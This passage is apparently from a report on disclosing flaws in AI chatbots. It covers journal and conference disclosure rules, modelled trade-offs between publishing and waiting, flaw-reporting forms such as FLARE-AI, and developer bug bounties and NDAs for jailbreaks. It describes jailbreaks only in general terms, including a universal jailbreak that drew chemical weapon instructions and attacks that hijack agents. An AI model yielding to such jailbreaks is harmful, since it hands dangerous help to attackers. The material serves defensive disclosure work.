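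Some journals use "embargo" more broadly. BMJ's *Publication embargo* applies to everything a BMJ journal accepts, from acceptance until the paper is online. During that time authors should not pass the material to third parties or discuss it with the media, apart from an embargoed press release. If they want to use it in a submission to a government body or a public enquiry, they should notify the journal at acceptance and make sure the recipients know about the embargo.

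An AI developer is also a third party, so an author with an accepted BMJ paper should ask the editor before sending it to the company, and can cite ICMJE's paragraph on public health hazards. Researchers' fear of the rules is most justified in this situation, but they can easily avoid it by writing to the developer months earlier.

### Why reviewers cannot send the warning

Reviewers and editors are often the first people outside the research team to learn of a flaw, but they are not allowed to pass it on. ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025) treats a submitted manuscript as the authors' private property. Editors may not even tell outsiders that they have received it, and reviewers must keep its contents strictly confidential. ICMJE makes an exception when someone alleges dishonesty or fraud, but no similar exception for a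 dangerous product.

If a reviewer advises an AI company and reads in a manuscript that the company's chatbot misses heart attacks, she is not allowed to tell the company. She can tell the editor that the authors ought to report the problem, and the editor can ask them to, but the authors decide whether to do so.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy forbids members of its programme committee, who review the papers, to share a submission with anyone except approved outside reviewers. The committee listed for the 2027 symposium includes researchers affiliated with Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research. A reviewer who works for a developer could therefore know of a flaw in their employer's product for months without being allowed to tell the colleagues who could fix it.

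Peer review is confidential to protect authors, whose ideas a reviewer could otherwise steal or reveal too soon. This confidentiality does not stop authors from telling anyone about their own findings. If they assume that the journal will warn the developer, the developer will get no warning.

### Conferences that expect a warning

Computer security researchers regularly find ways to break into products that are in use, so their conferences have had to decide what authors owe to the companies and users affected. The organisers of USENIX Security, another major conference in the field, explain their reasoning in their 2026 ethics guidelines. While researchers keep a vulnerability to themselves, users remain exposed, because an attacker may find it independently. If the researchers publish before telling the company, they also expose users, because attackers learn of the vulnerability before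 there is a fix.

USENIX expects researchers to tell those responsible as soon as they discover a vulnerability, unless they have strong reasons to wait. Those reasons must concern the interests of users or the public, so a wish to keep the result secret from competitors wouldn't be enough. Reviewers may reject a submission if the authors told nobody before submitting it and don't justify the delay. The paper should also state whom the authors told and what happened as a result. If a vulnerability affects many companies, USENIX suggests reporting it through an organisation that coordinates disclosure, such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

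IEEE's symposium gives authors a later final deadline for telling the company, though it strongly recommends that they do so before they submit the paper. If they haven't, they must explain why in the submission and describe their plan to tell the company. They must then do so by the deadline for their rebuttal, the written reply to the reviewers' questions. Authors who can't meet that deadline must contact the chairs, who allow longer delays only in exceptional cases. The requirement covers software vulnerabilities, weaknesses in hardware design and any other vulnerability in deployed systems.

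The USENIX rules have become less explicit for 2027. The preliminary call for papers strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. It refers authors to the 2026 guidelines for help but does not itself repeat the expectation of immediate notice. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every submission and can reject a paper on those grounds, so an author who has found a serious vulnerability would be unwise to treat the change as permission to wait.

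Both conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but explicitly allow authors to contact a company whose staff could be reviewers. Authors may tell vendors about vulnerabilities, give talks and post preprints during review, as long as they don't use publicity to reveal their identity to the reviewers. For its 2026 conference, USENIX also asked authors to declare a conflict of interest with any committee member who could identify them from earlier conversations about the work. That member then took no part in the decision on the paper.

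### Two findings under these rules

Suppose researchers find that when people describe the signs of a stroke to a popular chatbot, it tells one in five of them to wait until morning. The researchers plan to submit the study to a medical journal that follows ICMJE's recommendations. They can write to the developer on the day they confirm the result or during review. ICMJE doesn't require them to ask an editor first, though they should check whether the journal has stricter terms.

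If they think of it only after the journal has accepted the paper, they should email the editor, explain that people are at risk, and ask to send the developer the exact questions and answers that day. In the same email, they can ask to inform the health regulator. The danger fits ICMJE's description of a public health hazard well, so a refusal would be hard to defend. But they would not break any of these recommendations by telling no one until the article appears.

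On 1 July 2026, the second team discovers that a certain request to a model's programming interface, which other companies' software uses to access the model, returns pieces of other customers' conversations. This is a vulnerability because an attacker could exploit it. The team wants to submit to USENIX Security 2027, whose first deadline is 25 August. Under the 2026 guidelines, it should tell the developer at once. If it waited until the deadline, customers would be exposed for another 55 days without the developer knowing, and the team would need a convincing justification.

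With IEEE, the team could wait longer and still meet the final deadline. USENIX's rebuttal period ends on 12 November, 79 days after submission. If IEEE had the same calendar, the developer might not hear of the leak until 134 days after the team discovered it. But the team would have to explain in its submission why it waited, and reviewers could count the delay against the paper.

A team that tells the developer early can still give it time to fix the problem before the paper is published. USENIX will announce its decisions on 3 December and normally publishes papers from this round after the authors deliver their final versions on 14 January 2027. The authors can ask it to hold the paper until the conference opens on 11 August, almost seven months later. That is longer than the 45 or 90 days security researchers often allow for a fix.

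None of these rules requires the first team to warn anyone, even though the problem it found could kill people. USENIX wouldn't normally consider the team's paper, because the conference rejects work without a clear application to security or privacy. The strictest duties therefore apply to flaws that an attacker can exploit, although a chatbot can harm patients without an attacker. Medical journals could extend the duty by asking on the submission form whether authors have told the developer and, if not, why not. *JAMA*'s 1994 instruction on adverse drug reactions is a precedent for asking authors to report a danger when they submit a paper.

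## How long publication should wait after a private report

A private report lets the developer start on a fix, but researchers still have to decide when to tell everyone else. Security researchers have argued about this for decades, and many now wait a fixed period, often 45 or 90 days, before they publish a vulnerability. AI researchers who adopt these periods also adopt the assumption that publication helps attackers, which is true of only some AI flaws.

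### Three policies

Under full disclosure, a researcher publishes everything about a vulnerability immediately, without first warning the vendor (the company or project responsible for the software). The best argument for this is that attackers may already know about the vulnerability, in which case secrecy hides it only from users. Once users know, they can switch the product off, and the vendor has a strong reason to fix it quickly.

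Under non-disclosure, the researcher never publishes the details and at most tells the vendor. Most users can't repair software themselves, so they gain little from a technical report that could save an attacker weeks of work. The danger continues even after the vendor releases a patch (an update that removes the vulnerability), because many people install updates late or never.

Coordinated disclosure gives the vendor time to prepare a fix before attackers see the details, and the public still learns of the vulnerability eventually. Its weak point is the choice of publication date. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, explains in its disclosure policy (first published as Google Project Zero, 2019) that Google's researchers let vendors choose the date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some vulnerabilities were never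 fixed.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has passed vulnerability reports to vendors since 1988, objects to permanent silence for another reason. It warns in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that people who find a vulnerability and see no responsible way to make it public often feel they must publish it themselves to force the vendor to act. Insisting on secrecy may therefore lead to sudden publication.

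Not everyone who reports vulnerabilities sets a deadline. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left the timing open by default for bugs the company finds in other people's software. OpenAI expected its models to find more complex bugs, which might take longer to fix properly, and kept the right to publish when that was in the public interest.

### The 45-day and 90-day deadlines

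Since October 2000, CERT/CC has published vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the vulnerability, or later if the fix requires changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. It tells vendors its plans in advance and publishes their statements even when they disagree with its assessment. CERT/CC says it doesn't set a deadline of 30 or 15 days because 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet and a shorter deadline wouldn't realistically help.

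Project Zero allows 90 days. In 2021, Willis (2021) announced an addition for the team: if the vendor fixed the vulnerability in time, Project Zero would wait another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the patch. A vendor that narrowly missed the deadline could have up to 14 days' grace if it committed to a date. This is how the rule worked until November 2026:

| What the vendor did | When Project Zero published the details |
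|---|---|
| Released a fix on day 40 | Day 70 |
| Released a fix on day 85 | Day 115 |
| Promised a fix just after the deadline and released it on day 100 | Day 120 at the latest |
| Had no fix in sight on day 90 | Day 90 |

Most vendors met these terms. Project Zero counted 1,927 vulnerabilities between February 2015, when it introduced the grace period, and July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period, and Project Zero published the other 60 without a fix. It also reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Those vendors may have had other reasons to speed up, but the team could compare the results with its earlier experience of letting vendors choose the date.

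In July 2025, Project Zero began to announce vulnerabilities much earlier, within about a week of reporting them. It publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but holds back the technical details. Older policies treated telling the public that a problem exists and telling them how to reproduce it as a single step. Willis (2025) explains that many vulnerabilities are in components, such as the software that controls a phone's graphics chip. The chip maker may have a fix ready long before the phone maker builds it into an update, and an early announcement alerts the phone maker to ask for it. Willis argues that the announcement doesn't help attackers, because it contains nothing that would make the vulnerability much easier to find.

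### Why vendors need a deadline

Economists argue that vendors are slow to patch because they pay the full cost of hurrying, while their customers suffer most of the damage from attacks. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model this in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a public-interest body such as CERT/CC decides how long to keep a vulnerability secret, and the vendor decides when to release the patch. The vendor typically takes longer than is best for society. The public body can therefore reduce the total harm by shortening the secret period, and in some cases the vendor then releases its patch on the day of publication.

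When Arora, Telang and Xu let the vendor choose the quality of its patch as well as the date, a longer secret period did not always produce a better patch. This partly answers the objection vendors may raise that a rushed patch is a bad one. They also considered workarounds, steps users can take before a patch exists, such as switching off a feature. If some users can protect themselves this way, the best secret period is shorter. But this can also increase the total harm, because users who can't protect themselves may end up worse off.

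In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested whether publishing a vulnerability makes vendors release patches sooner. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities. They estimated that publication made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, raising a vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch from 1% to 2.5% would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40. Vendors also responded faster to severe vulnerabilities, and open-source projects were faster than other vendors.

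The researchers got consistent results from another public data set. But nobody assigned vulnerabilities to early or late publication at random. If finders tend to publish the ones vendors are already working hard on, the true effect is smaller. The data are also much older than today's AI products.

### The harm from a vulnerability

A small calculation shows why a deadline can lead to less harm than either secrecy or immediate publication. Suppose a vulnerability causes 1 unit of harm a day while it is secret, because a few attackers have found it on their own, and 10 units a day once it is public but not yet fixed. The harm stops on the day of the fix. The total harm is the number of secret days before the fix plus 10 times the number of public days before it.

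| Policy | Day of the fix | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, no deadline | 120 | 1 × 120 = 120 |
| Public at once | 20 | 10 × 20 = 200 |
| Secret, with a deadline that the vendor meets | 60 | 1 × 60 = 60 |
| Secret, with a 90-day deadline that the vendor misses | 100 | 1 × 90 + 10 × 10 = 190 |

These numbers are invented, and other numbers can reverse the ranking. The result depends mainly on how much publicity increases the daily harm. If a public vulnerability causes less than 6 units of harm a day, immediate publication does less harm than secrecy without a deadline. Below 3 units, immediate publication also does less harm than a deadline that the vendor meets.

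A deadline's advantage over secrecy also depends on how often vendors miss the deadline. If they miss it 46% of the time, the average harm reaches 120 and the advantage disappears. Project Zero published about 3% of its vulnerabilities without a fix, and at that rate the average harm is 64.

The table probably understates the harm from immediate publication. Its figures are based on publicity cutting the average time to a fix sixfold, from 120 days to 20. With the two-and-a-half-fold effect that Arora and colleagues estimated in 2010, the average would fall only to 48 days, and immediate publication would cause 480 units of harm.

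The model also assumes that a fix protects everybody the day it comes out. That is wrong for software that people have to update themselves, which is why Project Zero added its 30 days. It is more accurate for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers, where one change can reach every user at once.

### When there is no attacker

The fever medicine chatbot in the earlier example read pounds as kilograms and recommended more than twice the correct dose. Nobody has to exploit this flaw for it to hurt a child, and an attacker would gain little from hearing about it. But a parent who hears about it can enter the weight in kilograms or check the packet. Publicity therefore reduces the daily harm. If it falls from 1 unit to 0.5 and the company fixes the error in 20 days, the total is

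0.5 × 20 = 10

Keeping the flaw secret until a fix on day 60 would cause six times as much harm as publishing immediately. This result is also less sensitive to its assumptions than the previous one. If publicity didn't hurry the company and the fix still came on day 60, immediate publication would cause 30 units of harm, half as much as secrecy. If the company hurried but no parent heard the news, immediate publication would cause 20 units.

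In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) give another example, in which an independent auditor concludes that a model treats demographic groups equally, and someone later finds that it is biased against a group the auditor didn't examine. The developer should have a chance to correct the model, but its users, including members of that group, also need to know about the bias so that they can change how they use it. Delaying publication means they rely on the biased model for longer.

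There is still a reason to wait a little, because the finding may be wrong. Cattell and colleagues point out that everyone expects a machine-learning model to make some mistakes, so a handful of bad answers doesn't prove a flaw, and outsiders may find it hard to tell a sound report from a misleading one. A false alarm could drive people away from a chatbot that helps them. The developer can check the finding against its own records, and a week for this costs little. If the fix still comes on day 20, the total harm is

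1 × 7 + 0.5 × 13 = 13.5

which is only 3.5 units more than with immediate publication. If the developer hasn't replied after a week, the researchers can publish and state that they asked.

Early notice and delayed publication are therefore separate choices. Early notice helps the developer with either kind of flaw. A delay of weeks or months makes sense only when publication would increase the harm, usually because an attacker could use the details. In the fever medicine example, the researchers told the company on day 7 and published on day 60. Even if they needed that time to write the paper, they could have warned parents in a short public notice on day 14.

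### A flaw of both kinds

Some flaws cause accidents and also help attackers. For example, a chatbot that looks up medicine doses on the web might sometimes take the number from a reader's comment instead of the article. Most of the wrong numbers are honest mistakes, but anyone who knows about the flaw can plant a dangerous dose in a comment. Suppose accidents and attacks each cause 1 unit of harm a day while the flaw is secret, a warning halves the accidents, and full details raise the harm from attacks to 10 units a day.

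| Policy | Daily harm (accidents + attacks) | Day of the fix | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything secret until the fix | 1 + 1 | 60 | 120 |
| Publish everything at once | 0.5 + 10 | 20 | 210 |
| Warn users at once, publish the details after the fix | 0.5 + 1 | 60 | 90 |

The best policy here is to split the publication. Users need to know that they shouldn't trust doses the chatbot finds on the web, but they don't need to know about the comments. Project Zero's early announcements work similarly, though they contain less information than a patient would need.

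Splitting works only if the warning doesn't give the attack away. In this example, the warning does more harm than secrecy if it raises the harm from attacks above 1.5 units a day. Some flaws can't be described usefully without telling people how to exploit them, such as a chatbot giving instructions for making poison whenever the request is in verse. Ordinary users would also gain little from that warning, since they can't protect themselves from someone else's poison. In such a case, the researchers should tell the developer and wait.

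### Whether AI findings help attackers more

Disclosure deadlines for software are based on the idea that a vendor can usually produce a patch in time. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that AI researchers can't take this for granted. They argue that whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on several conditions, including whether attackers would have discovered the same thing anyway and whether defenders can put an effective countermeasure in place. Publishing a software vulnerability often favours defence because the vendor can write a patch and send it to users. This doesn't apply to a method for generating convincing fake news, which works on people's judgement and can't be fixed with a patch.

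Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about AI research in general, whereas a flaw in one company's chatbot is closer to a software bug. But Cattell and colleagues also think AI flaws are harder to repair. A software vulnerability normally has a clear remedy, while a flawed model may need retraining, a different design or a narrower purpose. Confirming that the repair has worked is also harder, because a model's answers vary.

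If a fix takes 400 days whatever anyone does, a deadline can do great damage. With the same daily harm as in the software example, secrecy causes 400 units of harm, while publication on day 90 causes

1 × 90 + 10 × 310 = 3,190

This is a serious argument for withholding the details of an attack that the developer can't yet stop, but not for staying silent about bad advice. If users can halve their risk once they know about the bad advice, immediate publication results in 200 units of harm over the same 400 days, while secrecy results in 400. A slow fix increases the harm from the wrong choice in both cases.

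One reply to Shevlane and Dafoe is that an AI developer that runs its own model can add a filter for all its users at once, while most software vendors have to wait for users to install an update. The filter may be imperfect, but it can reduce the harm while retraining continues. Developers of downloadable models such as Llama 3 don't have this advantage.

Another reply is that withholding often gains only a little time. OpenAI feared misuse of its language model GPT-2, so it released the model in stages, starting with less capable versions. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's later dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, describes an undergraduate who reproduced the model. Finding a flaw in a chatbot can be even easier, because an attacker may need only an account and some patience.

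### Whether 90 days is now too long

By 2026, this second reply had become the main argument against long deadlines for ordinary software. Language models help people find vulnerabilities, so two people are more likely to find the same one while it is still secret. In the model, this raises the daily harm during the secret period. If the daily harm rises from 1 unit to 5, a deadline that brings a fix on day 60 results in 300 units in total, more than the 200 from immediate publication. A shorter deadline that brings the fix on day 25 results in 125.

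On 13 November 2026, Project Zero ended its 90+30 rule, which allowed an extra 30 days for installing patches. It now publishes the details after 90 days whether or not a fix exists, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The deadline falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days because attackers can use language models to work out a vulnerability from its patch. It also finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

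Three days later, the AI company Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to look for bugs in other people's software, announced a similar change. Starting with reports made in January 2027, it will publish serious vulnerabilities after 30 days instead of 90 and all others after 45, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). It will agree a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as systems that run critical infrastructure.

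The two organisations disagree about whether a vulnerability's severity should affect the publication date. Project Zero argues that it shouldn't, because attackers are no more likely to find a severe vulnerability than a mild one. The simple model supports this, because doubling every daily harm doubles every total and leaves their order unchanged. But the model leaves out the burden that hurrying puts on a vendor. That burden is easier to justify for a severe vulnerability, which is a point in favour of Anthropic's approach.

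Limited evidence suggests that vulnerabilities now stay secret for less time. In a post quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Anthropic wrote that it was seeing "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery", but the quoted passage gives no figure. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company's bug bounty programme now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Because this is a count rather than a share of all reports, part of the rise may reflect more reports overall. Duplicates also come from people who chose to tell Google, so they don't show how often attackers find the same bugs.

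There is better evidence on how quickly vendors fix things, and it suggests that many aren't ready for a 30-day limit. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the team's reports from 2026. By 3 November, vendors had dealt with 57 of them, after a median of 42 days. Another 28 had been open for more than 30 days, including six that had passed the 90-day deadline. Vendors had met a 30-day limit in only 19 of these 85 cases. The developers of FreeType, a free program for displaying fonts, dealt with each of their four reports within four days, but four of the six overdue reports were about Google's own Pixel phones.

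A shorter deadline may speed vendors up, as the economic research suggests, but only if they have people to do the work. On its public dashboard, Anthropic counted 5,087 reports to open-source projects by 2 November 2026 and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. Some of the reports were recent, and 3,225 were sent without an independent check, so some of those may be false alarms. Even so, a shorter deadline won't enable the volunteers who maintain free software to clear such a backlog. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that Project Zero's new policy would eventually make maintainers "burn out and give up", ITPro reports. Vendors also warned Project Zero that a harsh deadline could make them fix the bugs it reported before more dangerous ones.

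Anthropic had not kept to its old 90-day limit. It was still holding back serious vulnerabilities it had reported before then, and it gave those projects 30 more days. This may have been considerate, but vendors have less reason to hurry if the finder often lets deadlines pass.

For an attack on a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers, 30 days is a reasonable starting point. That is long enough to build and test a filter, though often too short for retraining. If the filter works, the researchers can publish while retraining continues. If it doesn't, they can warn the public on day 30 and withhold the exact prompts for longer. The reasons for shorter software deadlines don't apply to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice without any attacker, because its users never had a reason to wait 90 days for publication.

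## Where a flaw in an AI model can be reported, and on what terms

Researchers who find a bug in ordinary software can write to the vendor's security team or ask CERT/CC to pass the report on. Those who find that a chatbot gives dangerous advice often have no equivalent channel. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI.

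A developer without a reporting channel may first hear of a flaw when a paper appears, even though the researchers would gladly have reported it earlier. Some developers that do have a channel accept certain reports only from people who sign away the right to publish them.

### Why software reporting does not fit

A software bug normally appears every time someone follows the same steps, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the fever medicine chatbot gets the dose wrong in 1% of conversations. If parents ask it about doses 100,000 times a day, it gives about 1,000 wrong answers a day. But an engineer who tries the researchers' question ten times has a 90% chance of seeing only correct answers, and may close the report as impossible to reproduce. She would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

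A report therefore has to state how often the failure occurs, and out of how many attempts. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a malware detector whose developer states that it misses one malicious file in ten. Finding 20 missed files doesn't show that the detector is worse than stated, because it would be expected to miss about 20 in every 200. If it misses 200 out of 1,000 typical malicious files, that is twice the stated rate, and the developer should explain the difference. The failure rate also matters after a fix, which may make the failure rarer without ending it.

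Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one model often exists in similar models from other companies. A report to OpenAI about the Oxford study's findings would have been relevant to Meta and Cohere too.

Many AI flaws are not security problems. The organisation that runs the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities defines a vulnerability by its effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. When a chatbot recommends twice the correct dose of a drug, no data has leaked and the service is running normally. A security team can reasonably decide that such a report is someone else's responsibility, but there may be nobody else to send it to.

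### Who decides what counts as a flaw

Cattell and colleagues want each developer to state in advance what its model is for. Many developers already publish a model card, which describes a model and its intended uses. The proposed card would cover the whole product, including its filters, and state its purpose, measurable targets and known limitations. Any unexpected behaviour outside that description would count as a flaw.

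The reporter would submit the inputs and the outputs that the model should not have produced. The developer would check whether these support the claim and whether the behaviour conflicts with the model card. If the developer rejected the report, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine company data that the reporter is not allowed to see. The developer would keep the examples of every accepted flaw and retest them regularly, since a flaw that disappears in one version can return in another.

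However, a developer could avoid complaints by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that the card for one of the French company Mistral's models is too sparse for their process. They propose that once enough people use a model for some purpose, flaws in that use should count even if the developer never listed it. Many people ask general chatbots for medical advice, so a developer could no longer rule out reports of flaws in that advice by writing "not for medical use" in the card. But they don't say how many users are enough, and the developer holds the usage figures.

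Longpre and Appel summarise a 2025 proposal by 34 authors that relies less on the developer's description. Researchers would fill in a standard report stating which system they tested and when, how to reproduce the flaw, which policies it violates and how often it occurs. Developers would open reporting programmes that cover safety as well as security, accept anonymous reports and let the researcher and developer communicate while the developer works on a fix. Developers would also promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.

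The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to every company affected. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the disclosure window and handle requests for more time. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre says that flaws now tend either to get lost in a developer's inbox or to appear on social media. A centre could prevent both if developers agreed to work with it.

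### Twelve reporting systems compared

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, shows more clearly how far existing systems are from this. It compares 12 reporting systems and draws on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run four of the systems. The others belong to public bodies, security organisations and groups that collect AI incidents.

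Only three of the 12 developers allow anonymous reports. Nine offer some route to publication. Eight have procedures for coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers make reports public or share them with competitors.

The length of the forms also varies, from 7 fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 at MITRE, a US non-profit that tracks attacks on AI systems. People who report flaws want short forms, but recipients want enough detail to act. Even long forms can omit what developers need most. Developers told the researchers they need the model version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, but most systems ask only for the model's name. Many published studies have the same gap, which makes them hard to reproduce.

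Recipients also want to know whether a finding is already public or soon will be, because this affects how urgently they must respond. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms include a question about this. Researchers who are about to post a preprint should give the posting date in their report, even if the form has no field for it.

### One report through FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues also built a reporting form, FLARE-AI, and released it as a free public demo in July 2026. To report the fever medicine error, the researchers first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last is yes, the form stops and directs them to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

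The answer to all three questions is no for a dosing error that the researchers found in a test. The form therefore classifies the error as a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm, and skips the questions about attackers. If the error had already caused a child to receive a double dose, it would be classified as an incident.

The researchers then name the chatbot and its version, describe the error and select physical harm as the type of harm. They rate its severity separately for an individual and for society, because a flaw that seems minor in one conversation can be serious across millions of them. They can add the steps to reproduce it, the error rate and their plans for publication. Six fields are compulsory, but a full report can have up to 30.

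At the end, the researchers download the report in a format that other organisations' software can read. The site suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, one possible recipient is CERT/CC, whose experts review the report and, if they think it is warranted, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. CERT/CC would suit a flaw that lets attackers steal data through several companies' chatbots. It may not help with the dosing error, because its own form covers only vulnerabilities.

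Automatic delivery was also limited at launch. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) wrote in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, and they named no AI developer among them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had helped with the design, but this doesn't commit them to answering reports. Until a developer confirms that it accepts FLARE-AI reports, researchers should send it the downloaded file themselves.

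No results yet show whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, reports that Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, warned that such systems can attract a flood of minor complaints. The form makes it easy to send one report to a dozen companies, so a bad report can easily reach all of them.

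### What five developers accept

Many of the developers' programmes deal with jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of such requests. Their terms vary even within one company, as four of the programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic show.

| Programme | What it covers | Publishing the finding | Telling other developers |
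|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security reports | Security vulnerabilities, not model behaviour | After a fix, on an arranged date | OpenAI asks researchers not to before a fix |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks involving biological risks | Restricted by an NDA | Unclear under the NDA |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Jailbreaks of certain safety filters | Only with Anthropic's consent | Unclear under the NDA |
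| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks | Yes, once the timing is coordinated | Yes |

OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge security reports within three business days. It asks researchers to keep the details private until it has fixed the problem or reduced the danger enough, but its policy sets no time limit. On another page, OpenAI tells people who report security incidents that they must share the information "unconditionally", so it is unclear whether they can set their own publication date.

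In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws that don't meet the company's definition of a security vulnerability. For instance, it covers attacks that hijack an AI agent if they work at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may also reward reports of other flaws if the flaws directly harm users and the company can take specific steps to fix them.

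The fever medicine error might qualify, because the harm is obvious and the company can make the chatbot convert pounds to kilograms. The Oxford finding that patients leave out important symptoms probably wouldn't, since there is no single error to correct. A programme that pays for individual bugs has some reason to exclude such findings, but the people who train the model still need to hear about them.

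Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* encourages researchers who find a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each company separately. Anthropic has replaced its older reporting programme for security bugs with a public bug bounty. It pays only for reports detailed enough for Anthropic to reproduce the problem, so a report of an intermittent failure needs particularly good records.

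Most other developers exclude jailbreaks altogether, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. They report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks and harmful content from any vulnerability programmes they have. However, Longpre and colleagues found that Google's bounty covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines.

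Google prefers users to report content problems inside the product, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could mark an answer as unsafe, but they had nowhere to explain how the jailbreak worked and received no acknowledgement. They also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks once given a few examples. Even if repairs do take a long time, that is a reason for Google to hear about the flaws early.

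SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Few reports could warrant an answer more, but one case doesn't show how the company treats every report.

### What a non-disclosure agreement costs

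Warning a developer is not a reason for medical journals to reject a paper, but an NDA with the developer can stop the authors from publishing at all. Under the terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, again with an NDA, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants in Anthropic's equivalent programme may not disclose jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after they are resolved.

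Some secrecy is reasonable because a working jailbreak could help someone build a weapon, and it may still work on another company's model after one developer has fixed it. But that is also a strong reason to tell the other company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether researchers who have signed either company's NDA may do so. If they may not, the NDA protects the first developer but leaves the public exposed to misuse of the other company's model.

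An academic who signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) may lose more than the reward is worth, because jobs and grants depend on publications. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Researchers who refuse to sign can still email the developer, but they may get no answer. Many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead, where attackers can read them.

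Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA that would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks already goes further by requiring no NDA, but it pays nothing.

They attribute this openness to outside pressure. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch, reportedly because of a cyber jailbreak. The type of risk may also matter. Companies can use details of a cyberattack to protect their own systems, whereas a prompt that gets a model to give weapons instructions is of little use to anyone except attackers and AI developers. This difference would justify stricter secrecy about the prompts, but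 not about whether someone found a jailbreak or how long it took to fix.

### Who decides how serious a flaw is

Developers usually grade reports, and the grade affects the reward and probably the speed of the response. Anthropic grades reports to its model safety bounty at its own discretion, using an internal rubric. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers are tempted to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Gleave says developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

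Both men have a stake in this dispute, because people who report flaws benefit from higher grades. This is one reason to want an outside judge, whichever side is more often right. The two men propose that developers publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. If managers overruled the expert, the case would be counted in published statistics.

Anthropic has published a draft framework for grading cyber jailbreaks and asked for criticism. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working on it. According to Quartz (2026), it has four measures:

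- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do
- how many kinds of task it helps with
- how easily an attacker can turn it into a weapon
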